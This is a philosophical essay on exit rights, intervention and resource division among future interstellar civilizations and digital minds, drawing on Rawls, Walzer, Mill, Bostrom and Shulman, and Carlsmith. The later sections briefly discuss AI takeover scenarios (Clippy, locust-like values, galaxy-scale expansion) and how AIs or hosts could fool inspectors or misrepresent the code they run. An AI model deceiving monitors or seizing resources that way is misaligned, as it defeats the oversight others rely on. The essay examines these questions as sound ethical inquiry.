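Defenders of exit often treat staying as a sign of consent. *Beyond exit rights* (Weinstock, 2005) describes the view then dominant in the philosophical literature. On this view, if nothing objectively prevents a woman from leaving a group that treats her harshly, and she stays, the state should infer that she values membership more than an end to the harsh treatment.

Susan Moller Okin argues in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early or against their will, and learn from childhood to defer to men. The fact that they stay is therefore poor evidence of what they would choose if they had a realistic alternative. A woman who can leave may still have to give up her family, her religion and everyone she knows. Holbo (2017),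 in *Thinking About Groups*, explains why critics like Okin think this is too much to ask of someone who only wants the equality other citizens already have.

Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, try to show that Kukathas's theory fails by its own standard. They imagine Meliha, who lives in a closed community and considers its treatment of women outrageous. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she doesn't know that other communities exist, so she goes on living against her conscience. If she finds out about them, she still has to survive the journey and support herself in a society for which nothing has prepared her. They conclude that freedom of exit requires at least:

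- honest information about alternatives and about one's own situation
- the ability to assess both
- the ability to live decently in at least one of the alternatives

They apply this to contented members too. Meghan, a judge, convicts a defendant in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence. She follows her best judgment, but the agency's conscience determines the verdict. Fatima's contentment may similarly reflect the conscience of whoever controlled what she learned.

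Kukathas has two replies. The first is that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises my pay gives me more to lose by resigning, but she doesn't wrong me. This is true, but a community can get someone to stay either by making staying better or by making leaving worse. Suppose staying is worth 5 to Meliha and leaving is worth 8. If her community raised the value of staying to 9, just as a raise makes a job better, she would stay and be better off. Instead, it keeps her ignorant and unskilled, which lowers the value of leaving to 4, so she stays but gains nothing.

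Kukathas's other reply is that the majority has a conscience too, and may sincerely think it wrong to help dissenters leave. He holds that freedom of conscience includes the freedom to reject freedom of conscience as a value. When the two sides can't agree, he thinks they should separate, although no fundamental right can settle the terms. Baccarini and Perhat answer that if conscience entitles the majority to keep people unable to leave, it's hard to see why it would not also entitle the majority to stop them from leaving by force, or to suppress what it regards as sins in other communities. The crusading civilization could then defend its wars as acts of conscience. To avoid this, Kukathas has to give exit priority over the majority's conscience, and the same priority supports giving members the abilities they need to leave.

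Green asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving one's country that the group's members need no rights besides exit. This is clearly true of a chess club. But leaving a civilization is at least as drastic as emigrating, and Rawls denied that a right to emigrate makes a state's authority voluntary. The excluded members of the hierarchical civilization would therefore still need rights within it, even if they had a good way to leave.

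Alexander himself doubts that many people would leave their civilization. Americans can move to Canada or to another state without great difficulty, yet few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. So a civilization might treat its members quite badly before many of them left.

### Leaving a star system or a simulation

Most of what Meliha lacks would be harder to provide between star systems. Suppose she learns about a tolerant civilization 100 light-years away. Her information is already 100 years old, and travelling there at half the speed of light takes another 200 years, so the society will have had 300 years to change by the time she arrives. Nozick points out that telling people who dislike a community not to join is a better answer than telling them to leave, because people put down roots. A traveller between stars can't fully rely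 on either answer, since she can't know what she is joining and may not be able to leave again.

The journey would also take far more energy than one person would normally have. A ten-tonne ship at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Someone with a generous allowance of 100 kilowatts would have to save all of it for 44 million years, not counting the energy needed to slow the ship down. But the Sun emits enough energy to launch more than two million such ships every second. A civilization that controls a star can therefore easily supply the energy for its dissenters to leave. Almost none of them could supply it themselves, so a right of exit that only forbids the civilization to stop them would be nearly worthless.

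Digital minds could travel as signals, which is faster and would probably use far fewer resources. However, transmitting a mind creates a copy elsewhere and leaves the original in place. If the hierarchical civilization transmits a copy of a dissenter and keeps running the original, one person is free and the other is still trapped. Deleting the original would solve this only if she regards the copy's survival as her own. If she wants to wait for news that the copy arrived safely, she has to stay another 200 years.

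The civilization could also secretly keep a copy of a digital mind who emigrates, and unlike a human emigrant, she couldn't be sure that no copy remained. Exit for digital minds would therefore have to include a right to have every remaining copy deleted and a way to verify the deletion. In a simulation, the host controls the only way out, so it could also alter people before transmitting them. Receivers might detect this if the dissenter could send them a digital fingerprint of her mind by a separate route, but the host may control every route.

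A dissenter who is free to leave her civilization also needs another that will admit her. Free association includes the freedom to turn people away, and Holbo shows how this can trap someone without direct coercion. If all the white families in a town agree not to hire, sell to or associate with one black family, and shun anyone who breaks ranks, that family cannot escape their power. Likewise, if every other civilization refused to admit the hierarchical civilization's dissenters, their right to leave would be useless. Alexander's open capital solves this problem, but an unlimited right of entry is dangerous when minds can copy themselves. The expanding civilization could send the settled civilization a million copies of one supposed refugee, who would then outvote its 1,000 members. A guarantee of admission could instead cover only one copy of each person.

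Finally, someone who arrives with nothing depends on her new hosts. Nozick asks what leavers may take with them, and whether they must first repay the community for their education or meet obligations to their families, but he doesn't settle these questions. Green cites *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), in which the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's communal assets. They could still look for work in the rest of Canada, but if other civilizations already own every star within reach and machines do all the work, a refugee may have no way to earn a living.

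The resources people can take when they leave also affect those who stay. Alexander expects oppression to decline when people can leave, because factory owners will need to keep their workers. But an automated civilization doesn't need workers, and its rulers might be glad to see dissenters go. The rulers would have a reason to treat dissenters better if departing members took resources with them. Suppose the hierarchical civilization has 1,000 members and 100 stars, and 400 of the members lack equal standing. If each member could leave with an equal share of the stars, the rulers would risk losing 40 stars.

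The rulers could respond by creating 99,000 loyal minds. The 400 would then be 0.4% of the population and could take less than half a star between them. To prevent this, the parties could fix each founder's share when they divide the universe and let it pass to that founder's descendants. Fixed shares would give rulers a stronger motive to hide the alternatives, so a right to take resources would also require protecting access to information.

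The parties could make exit much easier by keeping a neutral refuge inside each civilization's territory, with its own reserve of energy and matter. A dissenter would only have to reach the next planet, or a separate computer in the same system. She could learn what the refuge is like from recent reports, and it would still be there after the expansion of the universe had put other civilizations out of reach. But the refuge would offer her only a neutral place to live, and she might prefer to join a particular civilization.

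### Children and minds built to stay

A child can't use a right of exit until she is old enough to understand it, and by then her upbringing may have made leaving unthinkable. Under Alexander's UniGov, every child takes a class on the other communities and learns how to ask for a ticket out. Policy would go further and let the state remove a child whose parents deny her minimal care.

The hierarchical civilization might object that UniGov's class imposes a foreign worldview. Whether it does depends on what the class teaches. A teacher can explain that other communities exist, and how to reach them, without claiming that they are better. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls similarly requires that even children in strict religious communities learn that leaving their faith is not a crime. The class would still lead some children to leave, and their parents may find this very painful. But Baccarini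 and Perhat point out that protecting only the parents' conscience ignores the child's future conscience.

Knowing about alternatives doesn't help a mind whose makers built it never to want them. Nozick noticed this problem in his thought experiment, in which you can imagine people into existence. You could imagine them as wanting above all to live in your world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would never leave, so the world would pass his test for stability. He therefore forbids the creator to design a world knowing that its inhabitants will, as a result, most want to live in it, or will want to live with a particular person and do whatever that person says. The creator may still imagine people who accept a general principle, such as equal division.

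Nozick uses this restriction mainly to keep an imaginary market working, but it could become a rule for people who actually create minds. It would forbid the rulers of the hierarchical civilization to build servants who want only to serve them. It is less clear whether the rule would let the expanding civilization build minds that believe in maximizing happiness. That belief is a general principle, but the makers know that anyone who holds it will probably want to stay. A workable version might let makers choose a mind's initial beliefs as long as they leave it able to reject those beliefs and leave the civilization.

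If a civilization ignored the rule and built minds that would stay however they were treated, a right of exit could not protect them. The consent view, as Weinstock describes it, treats staying as evidence that membership is worth its drawbacks, but these minds' staying would be evidence only of how they were built. They would need enforceable limits on their treatment, or perhaps rescue from outside.

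### Whether exit requires a shared government

Exit seemed to offer a way for civilizations to live apart without owing each other the kind of justification that citizens of one society do. The *regress argument* denies that it can:

1. A right of exit is worth little unless someone can enforce it against a community that violates it.
2. Illiberal communities can't be trusted to enforce it against themselves.
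3. So the communities need a common enforcer that is stronger than any of them.
4. The enforcer has to make binding rules about education, property and the debts of people who leave.
5. A body with these powers is a shared basic structure, so the communities are no longer separate.

Baccarini and Perhat make a version of this argument against Michael Otsuka, whose *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) proposes a more egalitarian archipelago. Otsuka would allow theocracies and other illiberal societies if everyone has equal opportunities for welfare and an education that enables them to choose freely. He concedes that this education may threaten an illiberal community's survival. Baccarini and Perhat infer that the community's leaders will have a reason of conscience to abolish the education. They ask how the archipelago differs from a liberal state of the kind Rawls describes if a central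 power may stop those leaders, since Rawls's state already lets associations live by very different doctrines.

Kukathas could reject the third step. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that he denies Nozick's claim that the framework for utopia is equivalent to a minimal state. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), he sympathizes with some forms of anarchism, though he does not rule out every role for the state. Without a central authority, neighbouring communities might protect people's ability to leave by sheltering refugees and refusing to trade with anyone who imprisons dissenters. This could work on Earth, but a boycott would do little harm to self-sufficient civilizations, and a rescue fleet might take centuries to arrive.

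Treaty bots would be a better substitute for a common government. The parties could place one in each refuge with enough force to keep the route open, so that no central government would have to react across interstellar distances. But the parties would still need shared laws, because they would have to agree beforehand on the rules that all the bots enforce and on who could change them.

However, the argument's last step is too quick. A body that runs refuges, teaches one class and enforces a leaver's claim to a share of resources does not organize the economy or decide who may vote in each civilization. On Cohen and Sabel's view, it would owe everyone a hearing and a defence of its rules, but it would not have to make all the civilizations equally rich. If protecting exit only meant punishing people who physically block the way out, the body could be very small, but guaranteeing everything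 on Baccarini and Perhat's list would make it much more like a state.

People could move between civilizations, but they could not leave the enforcer that guarantees exit, even a small one, because its refuges and rules would be everywhere. Rawls thought this feature especially important. The enforcer's power would therefore need a justification that people with very different doctrines could accept. The parties could not base its rules on the value of an examined life, because Kukathas's fisherman may reject that value, but they might base them on the fact that no one can know which civilization their descendants will want to leave.

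## Non-intervention and the minds inside another civilization

A right to leave does little for minds built never to want to leave. Suppose the rulers of the hierarchical civilization create a million digital servants and run them on hardware that only the rulers control. The servants can't revolt, and most of them don't want to. Only outsiders could protect them. Philosophers have made three well-known arguments against outside intervention, but they had human populations in mind.

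### Mill, Walzer and Rawls on staying out

John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), asks whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers. His answer is that it usually may not:

1. Free institutions last only where people value freedom enough to defend it.
2. The only reliable sign that they do is that enough of them to win will face hardship and danger for it.
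3. The struggle itself also teaches them to value what they are fighting for.
4. So if foreigners free a people who could not free themselves, the freedom probably won't last.

Mill makes an exception for governments that foreign arms keep in power. Even people devoted to liberty can lose to a much stronger foreign army, so their defeat doesn't show that they value freedom too little. The servants are in much the same position, although their rulers are not foreign. Someone who can pause a whole population needs no supporters within it, so its failure to revolt isn't evidence of how much it values freedom. This could become true outside simulations too. Bostrom and Shulman think better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow and less dependent on popular support.

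Mill's last step still has some force. Servants built to obey might obey whoever replaced their rulers, so a rescuer would have to keep helping them for a long time. An exception to non-intervention for populations that "can't free themselves" would also be as convenient for an empire as Mill's own exception for peoples he called barbarians.

Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) relies more on the limits of what foreigners can know. Citizens may be entitled to rebel against a government that foreigners must still treat as legitimate. Foreigners know little about the loyalties and compromises behind another country's institutions, so they should presume a "fit" between the community and its government, and expect its citizens to resist an invasion. Walzer drops the presumption when a nation is fighting to secede, when another foreign power has already joined a civil war, and when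 a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its people.

He infers popular support from a regime's survival partly because soldiers and police officers come from the society's own families and villages, and they won't fight for long for a regime that nobody supports. An automated army can keep fighting without that support, so this inference fails if the rulers have one.

In *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, Beitz (2009) finds Walzer's idea of "fit" between a government and its people ambiguous, because Walzer sometimes treats it as something outsiders should presume, sometimes as what makes a government legitimate, and sometimes as a fact that can hold even when the government is illegitimate. As a fact, the fit between rulers and the servants they designed could be closer than any in human history. But Walzer wants to protect people's right to shape their own institutions,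 which these servants have had no part in shaping, and he says himself that slaves take no part in self-determination. Beitz also mentions the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who took an oppressed people's request for help as proof that the unity of their state had dissolved, but contented servants would never make such a request.

Walzer's argument limits what a rescuer may do. He imagines that Sweden has a chemical that, added to Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. The regime it would replace is brutal and subordinates women, but it has deep roots in Algerian culture. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics have value for them, even if they never chose that religion and politics from a range of alternatives.

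The rulers seem to have done something similar to their servants, except that a new mind has no earlier convictions to destroy. But once the servants exist, their convictions are values for them too, so the example counts against outsiders rewriting them to love freedom. Outsiders could stop the rulers from hurting the servants or making more of them, and could offer the servants the ability to revise their own values, but changing them without their agreement would need a separate justification.

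In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls argues that mutual respect between peoples is important enough to override the lack of liberal justice inside a decent society, and that this isn't merely because outsiders might make mistakes. He hopes this respect will encourage reform, but that reform depends on dissenters, so a population that can't dissent will never start it. The rulers could consult their servants every year, receive unanimous approval, and appear to meet Rawls's consultation requirement for a decent people. A defender of Rawls should therefore add that consultation counts only if the people consulted are able to object.

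### Human rights as a limit on sovereignty

Rawls limits how governments may treat their members. In *The Law of Peoples*, a society must respect human rights to be decent, and respecting them is enough to rule out forceful intervention. A state that violates these rights may face sanctions, and in grave cases military action. Rawls treats the rights as necessary conditions of any system of cooperation rather than deriving them from a theory of human nature, which should make them easier to extend to digital minds.

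But Rawls refuses to tolerate violators partly because outlaw states are aggressive, so everyone is safer if they change. The hierarchical civilization threatens nobody. In a later footnote, Rawls discusses a case like this, a developed society resembling the Aztecs that is harmless to its neighbours but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of them. He would first press it to change, and would accept intervention if the violations were egregious and sanctions failed. In *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, Katzer (2022) argues that the value of self-determination best explains which rights are on Rawls's list, but that it remains unclear whether outsiders may always enforce those rights by coercion.

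The list includes freedom from slavery and forced occupation, but this also leaves a gap for the servants, because nobody has to force a mind that wants above all to do its job. According to one line of criticism that Catherine Audard describes, Rawls tolerates too much because he separates how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members. This criticism becomes more serious when rulers can create members who will accept any treatment.

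Allen Buchanan, who criticized Rawls's law of peoples for ignoring the global basic structure, makes human rights a condition of statehood in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). Recognition gives a government legal powers, including those to make treaties and control a territory, and he thinks other states should grant it only to governments that meet a minimal standard of justice at home and abroad. On this view, a civilization that tortures its members can't appeal to sovereignty, because it never had a good claim to it.

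The *responsibility to protect*, which UN members endorsed at the 2005 World Summit, is narrower. Each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The members said they were prepared to act collectively through the Security Council if a state manifestly fails to do this and peaceful means are inadequate. The international commission that proposed the idea in 2001 also required that military action have a reasonable chance of success.

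That requirement would rule out most rescues between star systems. If news of an atrocity travels 100 light-years and a fleet then sets out at half the speed of light, the fleet arrives 300 years after the event. Victims whose minds run a thousand times faster than a human brain would have lived through 300,000 years by then, so protection would have to be in place before the abuse began.

### Mind crime and engineered consent

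In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for wrongs that an AI might commit inside its own processes. For example, it might predict people's behavior by simulating them in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, and delete them afterward. According to Ethics Unwrapped's summary, Rourke's *Mind Crime* (2025) uses the term for any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds. This wider sense covers the servants, who live on their rulers' hardware but not inside a ruler's mind.

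Bostrom's narrower sense of mind crime is harder for liberals, because preventing it might mean policing thought. Bostrom and Shulman accept that regulators may need to monitor harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thinking. Their example is a happy digital actor who plays a bereaved character. This is as harmless as human acting, unless the actor does it by generating an inner character who really grieves. In that case the thought contains a second subject, and the actor's freedom of thought is a poor defence for hurting that subject.

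The rulers might answer that their servants consent. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without it, but they don't think consent is enough. A maker can build a mind to agree, and an employer can search for an unusually compliant person and copy her. Suppose one person in a million would work without rest for nothing but electricity. If the employer makes a billion copies of that person, every worker has consented to terms that almost everyone else would refuse.

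Bostrom and Shulman don't object to designing a mind's motivations. They even want any mind that can judge its own creation to be likely to approve of it. But they would avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. For changes to an existing mind, they suggest letting a saved earlier version observe the effects and veto the changes. This would protect a free citizen whose rulers try to make her obedient, but not a servant who was created obedient, because she has no earlier version to consult. To judge whether the servant's life is acceptable, we have to look at the life as well as her opinion of it.

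### What an inspector would need

Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of what it saw. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it works. This could reconcile privacy with protection surprisingly well when a government inspects its own citizens' computers. Inspections between civilizations raise several further difficulties.

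To find a civilization's computers, inspectors would have to be present wherever it builds, because outsiders could not measure the heat it gives off precisely enough to work out how much computing it does. If a digital mind runs on 100 watts, ten trillion of them would use 10¹⁵ watts, about one part in 380 billion of the Sun's output. No distant telescope could rule out a discrepancy that small.

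Random checks work well once inspectors have a complete list of computers. If one computer in a thousand hosts abuse, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding a case. If only one in a million does, it takes about three million checks, which could still be practical if the inspector can copy itself. Encryption is a bigger obstacle, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that it may make some things easier to hide. The rules could treat refusing to decrypt a large computation as a violation, since there is less reason to refuse an inspector that forgets what it sees.

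The two sides would also distrust the inspector for opposite reasons:

- If it runs on the host's hardware, the host could alter it or show it a false scene.
- If it runs on hardware that outsiders brought, the host might fear sabotage or spying.

A sealed machine that both sides build and then destroy would help, but, as with a treaty bot, the less advanced side may miss something the other has hidden in it. Even an inspector that forgets what it saw can be used to spy. One yes-or-no report reveals very little, but twenty reports on well-chosen questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities. The parties should therefore define a violation in advance, so that nobody can use inspections to measure a rival's fleet. If the inspector forgets everything, the accused can simply deny the charge, so the inspector should probably keep the evidence of any violation and discard the rest.

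Even an honest inspector needs a test for suffering, and civilizations that disagree about consciousness will disagree about whether a given program is suffering or only imitating it. The settled civilization might accept the inspector readily, since it has few secrets and fears its neighbours more than their inspections. The hierarchical civilization would accept the inspector only if it believed that it would report cruelty but not every inequality. It would have good reason to doubt this if the crusading civilization had helped write the inspector's code.

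### On whose behalf

Rawls distinguishes a political case for intervention, which rests on reasons that peoples with different doctrines can share, from a moral or religious case, which rests on the intervener's own doctrine. He thinks the political case must prevail for peace to last. In an earlier version of his argument, published in 1993 and included in the collection *Global Justice*, he counts regimes as outlaws if their rulers hold doctrines that recognize no geographic limit. The crusading civilization has such a doctrine, but some of its objections to its neighbours may still be good.

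A good test for an objection to another civilization's practice has two parts: someone inside must be worse off because of the practice, and people who reject the objector's doctrine must be able to recognize the harm. The objector's claim to be acting for the inhabitants isn't enough, because crusaders who attack the worshippers of a rival god may sincerely believe that they are saving them from damnation.

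| Practice | Who inside is worse off | Does the objection need the objector's doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| The hierarchical civilization gives members who protest no say | The excluded members | No |
| It creates servants who suffer but approve of their lives | The servants | No |
| It creates servants who live well and want only to serve | Disputed | Probably, at least in part |
| The crusaders' neighbours torture digital minds | The tortured minds | No |
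| The neighbours freely worship a rival god | Nobody, unless the crusaders are right about damnation | Yes |

The happy servants are the hardest case. Someone who values autonomy will say their makers have deprived them of something important. Others will say a contented life of service is a good life, and that the objector is imposing an ideal of independence on minds that neither need nor want it. This disagreement looks a lot like the ones Rawls attributes to the burdens of judgment. It is a good reason not to invade on the servants' behalf, but a weaker reason to help create billions more of them.

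If the test required everyone to recognize the harm, a civilization could torture digital minds and block every objection by denying that they feel anything. It would be more reasonable to ask whether the minds work like beings whose suffering all sides already acknowledge. The crusaders' motives don't count against them if their complaint passes the test. Their neighbours should still be reluctant to let them carry out the rescue, because the crusaders might go on to close the temples.

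### The complicity argument

So far the outsiders have been deciding whether to enter a territory that already belongs to someone else. When the parties divide the universe, they are deciding whether it will belong to them at all. This supports a different argument:

1. Nobody yet owns the distant galaxies, and the parties decide together who gets them.
2. They can foresee that one party will use its share to create minds and abuse them.
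3. The share is what makes abuse on that scale possible.
4. People are partly responsible for a grave wrong if they knowingly supply the means for it and could reasonably have declined.
5. So the parties would be partly responsible for the abuse, even if intervening later would be wrong or impossible.

Mill is reluctant to help a people against its own rulers, but he condemns foreigners who help the rulers keep the people down. Pogge makes a related criticism in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). Other states now treat whoever controls a country as entitled to sell its oil, which gives dictators money to hold on to power and gives would-be dictators a reason to seize it.

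The hierarchical civilization could say that the others are not supplying anything, because its share belongs to it by right. One answer comes from Plato's *Republic*, which says you shouldn't return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you, even though it is his. Another answer, on a view like Steiner's, is that part of the share belongs to the excluded members, so handing all of it to their rulers would give that part to the wrong people.

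The second and third steps are easier to attack. Any civilization might become abusive in a million years, including the settled one, so a remote possibility can't justify refusing a share. The argument needs good evidence, such as an existing practice or a doctrine that requires the abuse. And if the hierarchical civilization is strong enough to take the galaxies anyway, refusing it a share saves nobody, while agreeing to one might protect more minds if the rulers accept some limits in return.

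The argument also depends on the kind of lives the created minds would have. If the parties refuse the share, these minds never exist. Nobody loses by this if their lives would have been miserable, but if they would have been happy servants, glad to be alive, it is hard to say whom the refusal protects. Parfit called this puzzle the *non-identity problem*, and it makes the charge of complicity much less clear for happy servitude than for torture. The problem doesn't arise for excluded members who are already alive when the resources are divided, since they will exist whatever the parties decide.

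### Refusal as domination, and conditional grants

Refusing a civilization its share could itself be a way of ruling over it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. If three civilizations can withhold a galaxy from a fourth until it lives as they prefer, they have this kind of power over it. They also gain from using it, because they can keep what they withhold.

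Rawls has similar worries about much milder pressure. In *The Law of Peoples*, he argues that a liberal people should not offer others subsidies to become more liberal, because self-determination is an important good and foreign policy should not appear coercive. Withholding a share of something that nobody owns seems more coercive than withholding a subsidy, which comes out of the giver's own wealth. Walzer allows some economic and diplomatic pressure but would not let foreigners determine another country's constitution. He admits that the line is hard to draw.

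These are good reasons to restrict how the parties may refuse, but they don't show that the parties must hand over the galaxies unconditionally. Rulers who want a share to control minds completely have weak grounds to complain of domination. The parties could answer the rest of the objection by applying the same conditions to everyone, themselves included, and limiting those conditions to harms that pass the test above. They could also put any refused share in a reserve that none of them may use, so nobody gains by finding a neighbour guilty.

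A conditional grant could require a ban on creating miserable minds, access for inspectors, and an open route for anyone who wants to leave. The parties could release the galaxies in stages and stop if an inspector found abuse. Suppose the rulers value a certain form of abuse as much as five galaxies, and inspections have a 50% chance of detecting it. If they care only about the expected number of galaxies, they will comply as long as they have more than ten still to receive. Once fewer than ten remain, the threat of losing them is too weak to deter abuse, so the last stages would need some other protection, such as a treaty bot already in place.

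Withholding all resources would punish a civilization's excluded members along with its rulers, so the parties should give each civilization enough to support its existing members, whatever its practices. That amount would have to be small, and it should reach the members directly. A thousand people who each use 100 kilowatts need only 100 million watts. A star like the Sun could run almost four trillion trillion minds at 100 watts each, so an unconditional grant of even one star would allow abuse on an enormous scale.

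## Criteria thinner than reasonableness

The parties could grant galaxies on the condition that a civilization is reasonable in Rawls's sense, but part of that idea matters little between neighbours who live light-years apart. Suppose the settled civilization believes that anyone who rejects its doctrine must be stupid or dishonest. It does not accept the burdens of judgment, so Rawls would call it unreasonable. Yet it keeps its treaties, treats its own members well and wants nothing outside its star system. Its low opinion of its neighbours seems a poor reason to give it a smaller share.

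A thinner criterion would determine which value systems may receive resources beyond what their existing members need, without requiring them to be liberal or to accept that honest people disagree. Harmless civilizations would be denied galaxies because of their beliefs if the criterion were too strict, but a civilization could use its share to torture trillions of minds or prepare an attack if it were too lax.

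### Five candidates

- *The boundary rule.* A civilization qualifies if it does not enter, damage or take anything from a region that the agreement assigns to another party, unless that party consents.
- *Decency.* It qualifies if it meets Rawls's conditions for a decent people, which include having no aggressive aims, respecting human rights and consulting its members.
- *The open rule.* It qualifies if it claims resources only under a general rule that names no party and that every party could use at once without their claims conflicting.
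- *Boundaries with a minimum.* It qualifies if it keeps the boundary rule and does not torture any mind under its control, create minds whose lives are worse than no life at all, or hold anyone by force who wants to leave.
- *Cosmic conformity.* It qualifies if it respects the norms of a wider community of advanced civilizations, as Bostrom proposes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*.

| Criterion | Settled | Expanding | Hierarchical | Crusading |
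|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary rule | Qualifies | Qualifies if it keeps to its own regions | Qualifies | Qualifies until it attacks |
| Decency | Qualifies | Probably qualifies | Fails until it consults its excluded members | Qualifies only if it has given up force |
| Open rule | Qualifies | Qualifies for a share, but not for everything it can use | Disputed | Qualifies for territory, but not for a right to end the practice elsewhere |
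| Boundaries with a minimum | Qualifies | Depends on the lives of the minds it creates | Qualifies if its excluded members can leave and it does not abuse them | Qualifies until it attacks, if it treats its own members well enough |
| Cosmic conformity | Probably qualifies | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown |

### Borders between civilizations

The simplest defence of the boundary rule is that what a civilization does with its own stars is its own business. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this idea in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), an essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Clippy, a stock character in discussions of AI risk, is a powerful AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines instead a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on making paperclips. A liberal society has no more reason to object to them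 than to stamp collectors. Carlsmith calls the desire to stop them a *meddling preference*, which is a kind of external aim.

Carlsmith then supposes that the sect prospers. By working hard and trading fairly, it becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, and most of the galaxies eventually become paperclips, while other people keep secure homes that are huge by present standards. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it differs morally from an invasion, because the distant galaxies belonged to nobody, and competing for unowned territory does not justify the violence that self-defence does.

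The expanding civilization could take over most of the universe in the same way, and the boundary rule would allow it. As Carlsmith acknowledges, the rule would also allow a future in which everyone obeys the law but love, joy and even consciousness have disappeared. People who value these things would have to secure enough territory for them.

The rule also doesn't settle where one party's space ends. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader called tailcalled gives the example of a tall building that blocks the neighbours' sunlight. The same reader expects people to start describing whatever they want as a boundary violation. The crusading civilization could do this by claiming to be injured whenever its neighbours worship a rival god. The parties would need to list the harms that count before anyone has a motive to invent new ones.

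Steven Byrnes, another commenter, takes no firm position but lists reasons why some people doubt that boundaries will last. Tiny machines that ignore borders might be easier to build than machines that defend borders. An AI that wants allies could copy itself instead of earning anyone's trust, so cooperation might lose much of its advantage. Byrnes is also unsure how an AI could prove that the code it shows to others is the code it runs. Carl Shulman replies that two AIs could openly build a third, a treaty bot, and take turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts. If each handed over a thousandth at a time, a party that stopped partway would have held back only a thousandth more than the other.

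A civilization that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible would have no interest in such a deal. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, calls these values locust-like. A utilitarian can usually copy a paperclip maker's strategy, because both gather resources now to use later. Neither wants to burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and if competition pushed them towards this, they could agree to stop. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn resources.

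One listener suggested tolerating every value system except locust-like ones. Carlsmith, who regards sadists as a separate problem, thought this would help if few other values had a similar competitive advantage. But he worries that enforcing it would mean preventing people from creating locust-like minds, or keeping such minds weak, which he compares to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. The line would also be hard to draw, since competition rewards anyone who begins to value growth for its own sake. A commenter on the talk estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value, but wanted serious safeguards if defence in space turns out not to be much easier than attack. The figure reflects the commenter's own values, but the condition about defence seems right. If borders are easy to defend, locusts can use up only their own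 galaxies. Otherwise, the parties would have to judge a civilization's values as well as its conduct.

Outsiders can use telescopes to check compliance with most of the boundary rule, because a civilization can't easily hide the seizure of a star system. The evidence may arrive centuries late, however. A civilization doesn't have to be liberal to follow the rule, just as kings who persecuted dissenters at home could still respect one another's borders. But the rule isn't neutral, because it requires the crusading civilization to leave alone something it considers evil.

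### Aims and claims

Unlike the boundary rule, decency depends on what a civilization wants. If the crusaders are waiting until they have enough ships, they keep the boundary rule today but are not decent. Such intentions are hard to discover. Seth Herd, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, worries that people with other values may pretend to be tolerant until they are strong enough to stop. Outsiders can read a civilization's laws and talk to its exiles, but this won't reveal what its rulers plan to do in a thousand years.

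Decency may also exclude harmless societies, because it requires a society to consult its members. If all the minds around one star merged into a single mind, it would have no members to consult and would fail a strict reading of this requirement. A lenient reading would let it pass, but would also let rulers qualify by absorbing everyone who might object.

Decency is also partly liberal, since it includes some liberty of conscience and a right to object. The hierarchical civilization could complain that its neighbours have no stake in how it makes decisions, though this complaint is less convincing if its excluded members also want a say.

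The open rule applies to the claim itself. Suppose the expanding civilization claims everything its doctrine can use. If a second linear civilization made the same claim, together they would claim twice the resources that exist. In general, if *n* parties each claim *c* of the total resources *R*, the claims are compatible only if *nc* ≤ *R*. A claim to an equal share for each founder always passes.

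Carlsmith reasons similarly about sharing power with AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligence should carry out what existing humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, to the extent that they would agree. Carlsmith argues that if AIs with interests already live among us, they should plausibly have a say too. He argues that their different values don't justify excluding them, because a small team of programmers could use the same reason to exclude most of humanity.

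Wei Dai argues in a comment on the essay that humans should keep the galaxies until they have worked out what is right, since they can give some away later. Carlsmith answers that the programmers could say the same to everyone else. The proposal fails the open rule because the parties' claims would conflict if each kept everything until it had finished thinking. Wei Dai replies that the cases differ because programmers who refused to share power would provoke conflict, and because small groups have a poor record in moral philosophy, while humanity as a whole has made progress. He adds that AIs do not yet have a comparable record. These are good reasons not to hand over everything early, but a common reserve would also allow the decision to be made later, without giving any one party control.

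The open rule's main weakness is that parties can design general rules to suit themselves. "Whoever arrives first owns the galaxy" names nobody and never gives two parties the same galaxy, but it could give nearly everything to the civilization with the fastest ships. The open rule is easy to check, because the parties can compare their claims before anyone leaves.

Whether the rule includes a liberal value depends on who counts as a party. If only civilizations make claims, the hierarchical civilization qualifies like any other. If individuals make them, its rulers can't take the shares of the members they exclude, because they would not accept a rule that let others take theirs. This is why the hierarchical civilization's cell in the table is disputed.

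### A minimum for every mind

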